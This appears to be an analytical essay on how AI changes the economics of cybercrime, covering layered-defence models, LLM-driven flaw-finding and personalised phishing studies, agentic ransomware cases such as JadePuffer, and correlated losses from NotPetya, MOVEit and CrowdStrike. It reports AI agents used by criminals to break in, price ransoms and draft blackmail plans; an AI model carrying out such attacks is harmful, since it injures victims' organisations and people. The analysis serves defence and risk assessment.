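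Garg and Dev suggest that AI will help whichever side is currently behind. When an organisation has many layers of defence, the attacker is behind because they have to get past all of them. AI would then narrow the defenders' lead in the organisations that have invested most in security. Garg and Dev offer no measurements to support this hypothesis.

### How many attempts layered defences can withstand

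Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a more precise account of what layers achieve. Worms and botnets already attack on a huge scale, but they repeat the same technique, so a defence that stops one attempt usually stops them all. AI could make every attempt different. If each of n layers fails with chance p, and attackers make N independent attempts, the chance L of at least one breach is

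L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

For small risks, this means the defences can withstand about N = L/pⁿ attempts. In Lohn's example, each layer fails 43% of the time (p = 0.43) and the defender accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of a breach (L = 0.001). Ten layers can then withstand about 5 attempts, and twenty can withstand about 21,000. Each extra layer multiplies the number of attempts they can withstand by about 2.3, so three more layers more than offset a tenfold rise in attempts.

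Better attacks are a bigger problem than more attacks. If AI raised each layer's failure rate from 43% to 60%, twenty layers would withstand only 27 attempts, and restoring the earlier figure of 21,000 attempts would take 33 layers. GPT-5.6 Sol never got into Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra got in every time it finished. That jump looks more like a change in the failure rate (p) than in the number of attempts (N).

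Layers can also give defenders time to notice an intruder, and then the attacker's speed relative to the defenders' matters most. In Lohn's model, if defenders take as long on average to notice an attacker as the attacker takes to pass one layer, an attack has about one chance in 485 million of passing twenty layers unnoticed. If only the attacker becomes twice as fast, the chance rises to one in 22,000. If both sides become twice as fast, the chance per attack stays the same, though attackers can make more attacks in the same time. Lohn points out that AI can't speed up everything. Attackers who use phishing still have to wait for someone to fall for a message, and defenders can slow an attacker down by requiring human approval for risky actions.

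These results change if attackers learn from failure. Lohn models this by assuming that once an attacker gets past a layer, that layer stays broken for them. The attacker then needs an average of n(1 − p)/p failed attempts to get through all n layers. The table applies this formula to the same layers and adds the attacker's chance of going unnoticed if each failed attempt has a 5% chance of detection.

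| Layers | Independent attempts withstood at a breach risk of 0.001 | Average failures before a learning attacker gets through | Chance that nobody notices the learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 13 | 51% |
| 20 | 21,000 | 27 | 26% |
| 30 | 99 million | 40 | 13% |

The two middle columns measure different things, but they still show how much learning helps an attacker. An attacker who doesn't learn would need about 21 million attempts on average to pass twenty layers, while 27 failures are enough for one who does. Against an attacker who learns, the layers help mainly by giving defenders more chances to catch them.

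Good detection can still make the defence work, but the outcome depends heavily on the detection rate. Lohn's example has 100,000 learning attackers and 15 layers, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break. If defenders detect 5% of attempts, the chance that any attacker gets through unnoticed is just under 5%. If they detect 10%, it falls to about one in 100 million. If they detect only 2.5%, then by the same formula a breach is practically certain.

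The AI attack tools of late 2026 fit the learning case, since the NCSC found that they learn from their failures instantly. It also found them noisy and easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in most areas but not in evading detection, where it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for its predecessor. Zero Energy had nobody to respond to alerts, so AISI's results don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would get past defenders who do.

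### When the layers fail together

Lohn gives every layer the same strength. This is a cautious choice, though it sounds unrealistic, because equal layers are the weakest combination for a given average failure rate. Two layers that each fail 43% of the time both fail in 18% of attempts, while one that fails 20% of the time and one that fails 66% both fail in only 13%. Equal layers are also weaker against attackers who learn. These attackers need on average 98 failed attempts to break two layers with failure rates of 2%, but 131 if the rates are 1% and 3%.

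This result depends on the layers being independent. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 finds a way past all twenty layers at once, such as the password of an administrator who controls them all. The defences then withstand only about 10 attempts at the same accepted risk, and adding more layers hardly changes that. If a bribed employee instead lets the attacker start behind ten of the twenty layers, the defences withstand only 5 attempts, down from 21,000.

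Zero Energy's builders had misconfigured a router, Zorz reports, which let the models reach the protected inner systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had worked on the design with a security firm and the NCSC, so companies with less expert help probably make such mistakes too.

Lohn also assumes that attackers keep what they learn to themselves, because defenders might overhear. But a single criminal who runs a thousand AI agents can share lessons among them at no risk. Lohn further assumes that defenders repair every broken layer once they catch someone. If the repair is incomplete, the next attacker may find several layers already open. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model exploit the progress that a different model had left behind on a target. But Lohn also leaves out a benefit to defenders, since a repair after one attack may shut out other attackers who relied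 on the same flaw.

### Police, frozen assets and unpaid ransoms

Even a successful break-in may bring in no money. The European Commission knew of no ransom demand when it confirmed the October attack, though the attackers may not have wanted money. A common objection to the argument is that criminals who do want money find very large crimes the hardest to profit from.

A very large theft draws more police attention than small ones. It can also lead governments to sanction the people responsible, and exchanges can freeze stolen cryptocurrency when someone tries to sell it. In 2021 the fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid a ransomware gang 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, after an attack that interrupted fuel supplies on the American East Coast. A month later the US Justice Department seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin.

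A large theft can bring in more than a small one even when most of the money is seized. A thief who keeps 80% of $5 million has $4 million, while one who steals $500 million and loses 90% of it to seizures still has $50 million. The larger theft would bring in less only if seizures took more than 99.2% of it.

The threat of prison may matter more. Suppose the smaller theft carries a 1% chance of conviction and the larger one 30%. In Becker's model, an offender who cares only about the average outcome would prefer the smaller theft if a conviction were at least as bad as losing about $159 million. Many people would consider a long prison sentence that bad, especially since the first $4 million probably changes a life more than the next $46 million.

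This deterrent hardly works on attackers protected by a state. They have almost no chance of being convicted while they stay at home, and a country already under heavy sanctions has little to fear from new ones. The NCSC noted in 2024 that North Korea continued to prioritise raising money through cyber activity to get round sanctions. Its hackers can also launder stolen money slowly. Freezes still hurt them, because a freeze blocks the money wherever the thief is.

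AI changes less for state-backed groups, however, because many of them already had the skill and time to attack large targets. It could still let the same staff run more attacks at once. The criminals who gain most from AI are those who could not attack such targets before, and most of them have no state to protect them. Very large thefts would therefore spread to these criminals only if they also found a safe place to live or gave little weight to the risk of arrest.

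Another objection is that large companies refuse to pay ransoms more often than small ones. They can usually afford good backups and lawyers, and they may fear breaking sanctions law. But a gang can demand more from them. If 60% of small firms pay a demand of $50,000, the gang earns an average of $30,000 per attack. With a demand of $5 million, it earns as much if only 0.6% of large firms pay, although each attack on them probably costs more. Thieves who take cryptocurrency or bank funds directly don't need the victim to agree to pay. A victim that refuses to pay may also lose almost as much as one that pays, as in the earlier example of the hospital chain.

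### Who would move up

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what attackers want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them operate on a larger scale. Criminals who want money will then move to whichever targets now pay better. Which targets those are depends on what the criminals could attack before.

For example, suppose an expert needs 80 hours at $100 an hour for each attempt on a company, and one attempt in 100 brings in money. Only companies that would yield at least $800,000 are worth attacking. If an AI system makes the same attempt for $168, the threshold falls to $16,800. If the value of companies to an attacker follows a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5, about 330 times as many companies are now worth attacking, and the average value of those worth attacking falls from $2.4 million to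 about $50,000. An expert gang with no limit on cash-outs would add many smaller companies to its targets, but it would have no new reason to attack the largest ones, which were already profitable.

A novice who could previously rob only individuals is in the opposite position. Thousands of companies are now within reach that no amount of effort would have let them rob before. The novice does move to larger targets, but mostly to ordinary companies, because there are far more of them than giants. For either criminal to shift towards the very largest targets, AI would have to raise the chance of success against those targets in particular, or the criminal would have to be limited by the number of cash-outs they can make rather than by attack effort.

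## The argument that AI makes small victims worth attacking

Cheaper attacks also make it worthwhile to rob people and small firms that criminals used to ignore. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that attackers have had to choose between attacking many victims in the same way and attacking a few in depth (Herley's "scalable" and "targeted" attacks). A language model can do the work of a targeted attack on each of many victims, so criminals no longer have to choose.

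### What a small victim is worth

For a criminal who wants money, Carlini and colleagues write the value of an attack as

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and building an attack on it

A human expert needs days or weeks to study a program, whether it has a thousand users or a million. Criminals therefore concentrate on popular software, even though its makers protect it best. The example below assumes that a criminal makes $1 from each user of a program.

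| | Popular program | Little-used program | Little-used program, AI finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Income | $10 million | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of the attack | $1 million | $20,000 | $100 |
| Profit | $9 million | −$10,000 | $9,900 |

With AI, attacks on a thousand little-used programs would together earn more than the attack on the popular one. The same ten million users would lose $10 million either way, but in a thousand events of $10,000 each instead of a single event. If criminals moved from popular software to the rest, losses would become less concentrated.

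Carlini and colleagues tried this on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. A language model read the extensions' code and reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of which were serious. The run cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, so an attacker would have to make more than 9 cents from each user to pay for the search. The researchers judged that too expensive in 2025. They wrote to the developers about the flaws, and only one replied.

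The equation also implies that criminals can raise the profit per victim by tailoring the extortion to each person. Ordinary ransomware makes the same threat to everyone, and people with good backups can ignore it. A model that reads all of someone's messages might find a secret that the person would pay much more to protect.

The researchers tested this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first compared a language model with an older tool that companies use to find sensitive data. *Precision* is the share of reported finds that are correct.

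| | Older tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords found | about 300 | over 600 |
| Precision | just under 70% | over 95% |
| Cost of searching all the emails | $1.50 | $60 to $100 |

The extra cost pays off if a password is worth more than $0.40, or a credit card number more than $4.48. This assumes that weeding out false finds costs nothing, which favors the older tool. At the prices Herley reported, under a cent per dollar in the account, a bank login would sell for $0.40 if the account held somewhat more than $40. But people email passwords far less often now than they did at Enron, so a search of modern email would probably find fewer.

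A stronger model also worked out from one man's emails that he was having an affair with a colleague. Running that model over the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, the search would cost $20 per employee, which is a lot when most people have no such secret. But prices fall quickly. GPT-4o mini was more than 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 was at launch, and better at finding the passwords. Another 100-fold drop would bring the cost of a search for secrets down to 20 cents per person.

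Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) automated more of the crime with a laboratory prototype, described in *Ransomware 3.0*. Once the malware was on a computer, a language model ran the attack, choosing which files to target and writing a ransom note that referred to them. One complete run cost about $0.70. That figure excludes breaking into the computer, negotiating the ransom and collecting it, because the prototype does none of these. The researchers expect criminal groups to use such systems against victims who were not worth a human operator's time.

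### Models are no longer weaker than experts

Carlini and colleagues assumed that language models were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. They concluded that AI would mainly make common attacks more widespread, and would do little to help skilled groups that steal millions from a single victim.

The assumption was reasonable in 2025 but no longer holds. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest test network in all 12 attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individual criminals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

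The value equation still holds, because it depends on what an attack costs and brings in, whoever carries it out. Better models strengthen the case for attacking small victims. In 2025 the researchers had to confirm every flaw by hand because the model could not, and that labour would have cost a criminal far more than the $270 search. However, it no longer follows that criminals using AI will leave large targets alone. The argument is now a reason to expect more attacks on small victims, but not a shift towards them.

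Many criminals may still be in the position the 2025 paper describes. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found no one using its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, for malicious hacking. The attackers it caught were using its weaker models.

### How well personalised phishing works

Phishing provides the best measurements of what happens when attackers can tailor attacks to individuals with little effort. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to about 7,700 people at a university. Their software searched the web for each address, wrote a short profile of the person and composed an email to match, all with free models on the researchers' own hardware. Of the recipients of these emails, 10.0% clicked on the link, compared with 3.9% for generic phishing. The rate was 24.2% for emails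 that a person researched and wrote, though the researchers sent only 100 of them.

The software's emails cost less than $0.03 each, while the 100 written by hand took nearly 12 hours. The next table prices that labour at $7.25 an hour, the wage Herley used, and adds a cent per email for sending. The last column shows the range in which each method earns the most from a fixed list of addresses.

| | Clicks per 1,000 emails | Cost per 1,000 emails | Best choice if a click is worth |
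|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 39 | $10 | $0.26 to $0.49 |
| Personalised by software | 100 | $40 | $0.49 to $5.90 |
| Personalised by a person | 242 | $880 | more than $5.90 |

Automatic personalisation therefore suits victims of modest value, and a criminal with a list of rich targets would still do better to write the messages by hand. If software matched the human success rate without costing much more than it does now, it would be the best choice for rich targets too.

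The value of a click is much less certain. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) assume that a successful phish brings in $136. Because they lack data on crime, they use the share of clicks that lead to a sale in legitimate marketing, which has a median of 2.35%. At that rate, a click is worth about $3.20, which is within the range where software does best. The lowest and highest rates they consider give $0.80 and $10.70.

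In their own experiment, 101 people recruited around universities received phishing emails. Of those sent a generic email, 12% clicked, compared with 54% of those sent emails that AI had researched and written on its own. Emails by human experts also got 54%, but matching them is less impressive than it sounds, because the AI wrote a different email for each person while the experts sent their whole group the same email about a research project. The participants had also signed up expecting marketing emails that matched their interests, which may have made them more likely to click.

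Heiding and colleagues put the cost of an AI email at about 5 cents, including a cent for sending, and found that a person needed 34 minutes to do the same research and writing. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, had estimated $0.34 for an automated personal email and $0.25 for an ordinary one. The main remaining expense is building the system, which they estimate at about $16,000. A criminal who could otherwise earn an average Russian wage would break even after 2,859 targets at the highest rate of converting clicks into money, and after 54,123 at the lowest. The calculation leaves out the time needed to turn clicks into money, so the real break-even numbers are higher.

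Personal details don't always make a phishing email more convincing. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers phishing emails with varying amounts of information about their jobs. The share who said they would click rose from 31.9% when the email gave only the employer's name to 43.0% when it mentioned a colleague and a shared project. But of the comments on the personal details that were clearly favourable or unfavourable, a third were unfavourable, usually because some detail was wrong. The workers knew that every email was fake, so the figures are useful only for comparing the emails with each other.

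Czybik and colleagues found that emails personalised by AI models worked better on obscure people than on prominent ones. People with little or moderate public information about them clicked about 12% of the time, and those with the most clicked about half as often. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and drifted off the subject, so the emails were less personal. Better models may not have this weakness.

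The nearly threefold advantage over generic phishing may come partly from who received the personalised emails, rather than from the writing. They went only to people about whom the web search had found something. Among such people, generic emails had click rates of up to 7.6%, well above the 3.9% average for generic phishing. But *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, points out that the models were simple and that all the participants had received security training. Criminals with better models and less wary victims might do better.

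### One criminal, many organisations

Extortion tailored to each victim appeared in practice within months of the paper by Carlini and colleagues. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The agent helped break in, then analysed stolen financial records to work out what each victim could afford. The ransom notes cited the victim's finances and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000. The agent also drew up plans to blackmail people whose data was in the stolen files. Anthropic does not say how much the criminal collected.

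Less skilled attackers have reached many more victims but gained less. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group with limited technical ability who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check. The attackers repeatedly failed against up-to-date systems and moved on to easier ones. They also left their plans and their victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server, which is how Amazon learned so much about them.

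The errors in a case from July 2026 were worse. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reports that a single hacker used AI agents for most of a ransomware attack that the security company Sysdig named JadePuffer. When part of the attack failed, the agent rewrote the code in 31 seconds. But according to The Decoder's *JadePuffer is the first agentic ransomware operation*, the agent never saved the key needed to unlock the data, so the victim could not recover it. The attacker had no way to collect a ransom either, because the payment address in the note was a well-known example from developers' documentation. The Decoder also notes that nobody has independently confirmed the account and that Sysdig sells protection against such attacks.

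Carlini and colleagues argue that unreliable models are good enough for crime, because a criminal whose attacks fail 10% of the time loses only 10% of the value. This is true of someone who robs thousands of people, and it is another reason to expect AI to shift crime towards small victims. A single mistake matters more to a criminal who has spent months preparing one large theft. The argument also assumes that failures are independent. If an agent put the same useless payment address in every ransom note, the criminal would earn nothing.

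Criminals can also use small software to break into large organisations. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it, who searched 1.8 million phone apps for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Together with keys stolen from programmers, these enabled most of the break-ins that Anthropic links to the affiliate. Nobody would have searched that many apps by hand. The attacker gained from obscure software, as the value equation predicts, but used it to reach organisations worth extorting. This attacker was careless too, and exposed the address of one of their own servers.

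Anthropic chose its cases because they were unusual, so they are weak evidence of how common such crimes are. They do show that one person can now extort many organisations at once.

### Collecting from small victims

A ransom has to cover the cost of collecting it as well as the cost of breaking in. Suppose that each attempt takes $200 worth of human work, that one victim in 20 pays, and that negotiating with each payer and laundering the money costs another $100. The criminal then needs an average ransom of $4,100 to break even. If software makes each attempt for 70 cents, the break-even ransom falls to $114. Of that, $100 is the cost of handling the payment, so even free attempts would only lower the threshold to $100. Victims who would pay less than that would remain unprofitable to attack until handling payments became cheaper too.

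AI may reduce some of that cost. Sysdig told Axios that the JadePuffer agents also dealt with the victim. CivAI, an American non-profit, argues in its essay *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime* that criminals have left most stolen data unused because it is hard to profit from, but that AI could pick out the most damaging items and write a threat to suit each person. It expects criminals to give ordinary people the kind of attention they once reserved for millionaires.

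Moving money out of a bank is harder to automate. Carlini and colleagues had a model transfer $500 through the website of a large international bank for $3 in computing. A thief could not have done the same, because this bank asks customers for a second confirmation before it sends money to anyone new, and cheaper AI does not remove that check.

Herley's point that mass theft lowers the price of stolen goods applies here too. If a hundred gangs searched stolen mailboxes for passwords, the price could fall below the $0.40 that makes the search worthwhile. Extortion partly avoids this problem because the main buyer of a secret is the victim, who would pay no less for it because other people are being blackmailed. But extortionists can still reduce each other's income, since people who hear that victims paid and got nothing back, as would have happened with JadePuffer, have less reason to pay.

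Defenders can automate too, and a large email provider can protect millions of small customers at once. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 363 phishing emails, and it caught 97.25% of them. If a filter did as well against the software in the Berlin study, only about 3 in 100 emails would arrive, and a click would have to be worth about $14.50 to cover the cost of sending all the emails. Attackers would then lose money by phishing people of modest means and would have to go back to richer targets.

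Filters that good may be some way off. The model raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. No email provider could block that much legitimate mail. In an experiment by Czybik and colleagues, the university's commercial filter flagged one of 3,949 phishing emails. The researchers add that a filter could have recognised the sender names their emails reused, so a criminal who wants to avoid detection has to keep changing such details.

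AI companies can also close criminals' accounts. This still matters because hackers mostly use Claude and ChatGPT and find open models harder to run, according to a security analyst who spoke to Axios. It will matter less as open models become easier to use.

Customers of a big bank or email provider will get these defences without doing anything, while a small firm that runs its own systems will have to install and maintain them. Small firms also have more money than most individuals, so they are the small victims most likely to become worth attacking.

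### Both ends at once

The arguments for large and small targets are compatible, because AI could make small victims profitable and also put very large ones within reach. A stronger version of this idea is that attacks on medium-sized targets would decline. Skilled gangs that now extort medium-sized companies can handle only a limited number of victims, and they might switch to the largest targets once they can break into them. Meanwhile, novices with automated tools would rob whoever has the weakest protection.

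So far there is little sign that medium-sized attacks are becoming less common. When the cost of attacking a company fell from an expert's wages to $168 in the earlier example, most of the newly profitable victims were ordinary companies. The demands in the 2025 extortion case, which ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, were also medium-sized. More plausibly, medium-sized attacks will increase, but more slowly than small and large ones, as in this invented example.

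| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Small attacks ($1,000 each) | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Medium attacks ($100,000 each) | 200 | 300 |
| Large attacks ($20 million each) | 1 | 4 |
| Share of loss: small, medium, large | 20%, 40%, 40% | 31%, 19%, 50% |

Medium attacks are 50% more frequent in the later year, yet their share of the loss has halved. A single tail exponent can't describe such a year accurately. The exponent rises from about 0.85 to 1.1 when an analyst estimates it from the small and medium attacks, which looks like a shift towards small crime, but it falls from 1.0 to about 0.8 when the analyst uses the medium and large attacks, which looks like a shift towards catastrophe.

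## One weakness, many victims

An attack can cause an enormous loss because its victim is rich, or because thousands of ordinary victims share a weakness. Henderson and colleagues, for example, count the data thefts from the hotel chain Marriott and the bank Capital One among the largest known losses at a single company, and think they probably used up insurance of $350 million and $400 million. Losses from a shared weakness can grow much larger, because they are limited by the number of organisations that have it rather than by the wealth of any one of them.

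Imagine 1,000 companies that each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an attack. On average, ten of them lose money each year. If the attacks are independent, 25 or more companies lose money in fewer than one year in 10,000. If every attack goes through one program that all the companies use, no company loses anything in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year all 1,000 lose $1 million each.

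Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If n companies each have a chance p of a loss, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always lose money together), the standard deviation of the number of victims is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

The standard deviation measures how far a year typically is from the average. For the 1,000 companies, it is 3 when ρ is 0, 10 when ρ is 0.01 and 32 when ρ is 0.1. Even a correlation too weak to notice between two companies greatly increases the variation among 1,000, because it applies to almost 500,000 pairs.

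### How a weakness reaches many victims

Harm can spread through malware that copies itself between computers, software that many organisations run, or a supplier that many organisations use. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in June 2017, combined all three. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to get their files back.

NotPetya entered victims' networks through M.E.Doc, a tax program from a Ukrainian software firm. Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), in *NotPetya*, report that about a million businesses, 80% of those in Ukraine, used the program. The attackers reportedly stole an employee's password and exploited a server that nobody had updated for four years. They then hid a backdoor in the program's updates, which customers installed.

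From there the malware spread by itself. It used EternalBlue, an attack tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, to break into Windows computers that lacked a fix from Microsoft. It also used the tool Mimikatz to read passwords from the memory of those computers. With an administrator's password it could get into computers that did have the fix, so one unpatched computer could be enough to infect a whole network.

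The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa, and its Ukrainian office was poorly separated from the rest of its network. NotPetya paralysed 17 of Maersk's 76 ports. It also wiped the servers that determined who could log in to which system. Maersk had about 150 of these servers and had set them up so that each could be restored from the others, but it had not planned for losing them all at once. Only one survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had disconnected the office there.

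*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) lists the costs that eight listed companies reported from NotPetya, which came to about $1.8 billion. The drug maker Merck reported $670 million and Maersk $300 million. The advertising company WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully integrated. The eight companies' customers lost an estimated $7.3 billion, four times as much as the companies themselves, and customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The paper found no significant losses among the customers' own customers, so the damage seems to have stopped with the direct customers.

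Cl0p carried out the 2023 MOVEit thefts by attacking each installation over the internet, without self-spreading malware. Security Affairs' *Clop ransomware gang claims the hack of hundreds of victims* reports that about 2,500 installations were publicly accessible. By June 2024, Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* had listed 2,773 affected organisations and 95.8 million affected people. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 84% of the known victims lost data through a supplier. Those figures imply that Cl0p robbed roughly 440 organisations directly and another 2,300 through suppliers. Some victims were exposed because their vendor's contractor had a subcontractor that used MOVEit.

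Estimates of what MOVEit cost differ 16-fold. Emsisoft multiplied the number of people affected by $165, a standard cost per stolen record, and got $15.8 billion. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, objects that by this method one mid-sized victim, the insurer Wilton Re, would have lost $198 million, almost 80% of its yearly premiums. The insurers he asked all put the total below $1 billion, and he settled on $1 billion, or about $360,000 per organisation. Cl0p gained much less, an estimated $75 million to $100 million from a handful of victims who paid very large ransoms (Infosecurity Magazine, *Clop Could Make $100m from MOVEit Campaign*).

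A single fault can harm many organisations at once even without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that by then it had affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports disruption at one in four of the 500 largest American companies, including every airline on the list. The average loss ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024).

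An attacker who took over CrowdStrike's updates, as the Russians took over M.E.Doc's, could have reached the same computers and would have had no reason to withdraw the update or leave the files intact.

### Twenty-four catastrophes since 1998

Johansmeyer's catalogue lists 24 such events, each with many victims and an estimated loss of at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. It excludes attacks on single victims, however costly. Together the events cost about $356 billion, and two email worms, SoBig and MyDoom, account for 41% of that.

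| Period | Events | Total loss | Largest event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 14 | $293 billion | SoBig, $73 billion |
| 2005–2016 | 4 | $40 billion | Storm Worm, $17.5 billion |
| 2017–2022 | 2 | $18 billion | NotPetya, $13 billion |
| 2023–2024 | 4 | $5 billion | CrowdStrike, $1.7 billion |

Johansmeyer argues that catastrophes have become rarer and less costly as defences have matured. But the recent ones have come closer together. In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, he counted four in 16 months, though he considers their cost manageable.

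The early figures are poor. Johansmeyer found 93 estimates in 20 sources, many of them popular articles about the worst computer viruses, and he admits that he often had to use his judgement to choose between estimates. For SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen, which make up 57% of the total, he relied largely on Mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear. But the decline would remain even if those four caused only a tenth of the estimated losses, because the years up to 2004 would still account for more than 60% of the total.

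Some recent loss estimates may be too low. The $1.6 billion for the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, is the upper end of what its owner expected to lose. It excludes losses at the clinics and hospitals that depended on the company. After NotPetya, the customers of the companies hit by the malware lost more than the companies themselves. For the CrowdStrike outage, Johansmeyer chose an estimate of $1.7 billion over the $5.4 billion that Parametrix calculated for the largest American companies alone, because the lower figure was closer to what insurers expected to pay.

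### What insurance claims imply about larger events

Only six of these events happened in the last ten years, too few to estimate how often larger ones will occur. Henderson and colleagues therefore added smaller common-cause events ("cyber kittens") from their 2020 to 2024 insurance claims, bringing the total to more than 150. They checked 600 of the AI model's labels by hand and found four errors, all among the 300 claims the model linked to a shared event.

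Henderson and colleagues measure an event's size by the number of organisations that filed claims, giving more weight to years with fewer claims in the data. This is only a rough stand-in for loss, and they accept that losses from two events with the same number of victims can differ tenfold. All four of Johansmeyer's catastrophes from those years are among the ten largest events by victim count, but the attack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers, ranks only seventh.

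A power law fits the victim counts well. The paper's exponent is 1.74, but it follows Newman's convention, so the tail exponent a is 0.74. An event ten times as large is therefore 10 to the power 0.74, or about 5.5, times rarer. The printed equation has 1.74 instead of 0.74, which would make such an event 55 times rarer, but the result given is the correct 5.5.

To estimate return periods (the average number of years between events of at least a given size), the researchers drew 10,000 random samples from their data and fitted a power law to each. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the results. It uses their figure of $2 billion for the loss from MOVEit, the largest event in the data. The last column is each loss divided by its return period.

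| Size relative to MOVEit | Loss | Mean return period | Standard deviation | Loss per year of return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 4 years | 3 years | $0.5 billion |
| 10 | $20 billion | 28 years | 40 years | $0.7 billion |
| 100 | $200 billion | 206 years | 621 years | $1.0 billion |
| 1,000 | $2 trillion | 906 years | 4,486 years | $2.2 billion |

Henderson and colleagues find this encouraging because the insurance market coped with two natural disasters in the last 20 years that each cost more than $200 billion. A computer attack of that size once every two centuries would be a smaller problem.

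An exponent below 1 doesn't support such a reassuring reading, because the largest and least familiar events then contribute most to the average yearly loss, as the last column of the table shows. If losses had no upper limit, that average would be infinite. Nor is $200 billion the worst case, since this power law implies that a $2 trillion loss is only about four times rarer.

The researchers suggest two reasons why real losses might be smaller than that. When news of NotPetya spread, some companies switched off their computers before it could reach them. Larger data breaches also tend to cost less per stolen record. But the researchers didn't include either effect in their calculation, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

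The figure of 206 years is also less reliable than it looks. A standard deviation three times the mean implies that a few samples gave extremely long return periods and pulled up the average. For example, if return periods of 20 years and 400 years are equally plausible, their mean is 210 years, but the average yearly chance of the event is 2.6%, or once in 38 years. Applying the best-fitting exponent to the four-year figure for a MOVEit-sized event gives about 127 years for an event a hundred times as large.

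Henderson and colleagues also tried two distributions that make very large events rarer than a plain power law does: a lognormal, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law, and a power law with a cutoff that suppresses the largest events. Both fitted slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The team kept the plain power law because they wanted a worst case. The claims can't show which of the three holds for events a hundred times larger than any in the data.

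Comparing the estimates with older events doesn't settle the matter either. With Johansmeyer's figure of $1 billion for MOVEit, the model predicts a loss of $10 billion or more about every 28 years. His catalogue lists ten such losses since 1998 (Henderson and colleagues count nine), but only three came after 2004. Either the early estimates are far too high, or large events have become less frequent, in which case their frequency could change again.

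The method also assumes that loss grows in proportion to the number of victims. MOVEit cost about $360,000 per organisation on Johansmeyer's estimate, while the eight companies in the NotPetya study lost an average of $227 million each. Those eight were unusually large, but NotPetya also stopped their work, whereas Cl0p only copied data in the MOVEit attack. An attack that stopped work at as many organisations as MOVEit exposed could cost far more than MOVEit did.

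### Whether AI makes losses more correlated

The insurance claims end in 2024, so they mostly cover attacks made before AI agents could carry out long break-ins. AI could raise the correlation between losses if it lets criminals exploit a new flaw at more sites before anyone repairs it. Turgal (2026), in *The Coming Wave of Large-Scale AI-Enabled Cyberattacks*, expects AI agents to scan thousands of organisations and attack them within minutes. He acknowledged in May 2026 that no truly large AI-enabled attack had happened yet. Turgal is an executive at a security company, and his article is a forecast with no measurements.

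MOVEit gives some idea of how much speed could matter. Cl0p was stealing data by 27 May 2023, and the program's maker released a patch on 31 May. A senior American official told reporters that many organisations installed it in time (Insurance Journal, 2023). If each of the 2,500 accessible installations belonged to a different organisation, fewer than one in five of those organisations were known direct victims. A faster gang could have robbed up to about six times as many organisations directly, and reached more of their customers.

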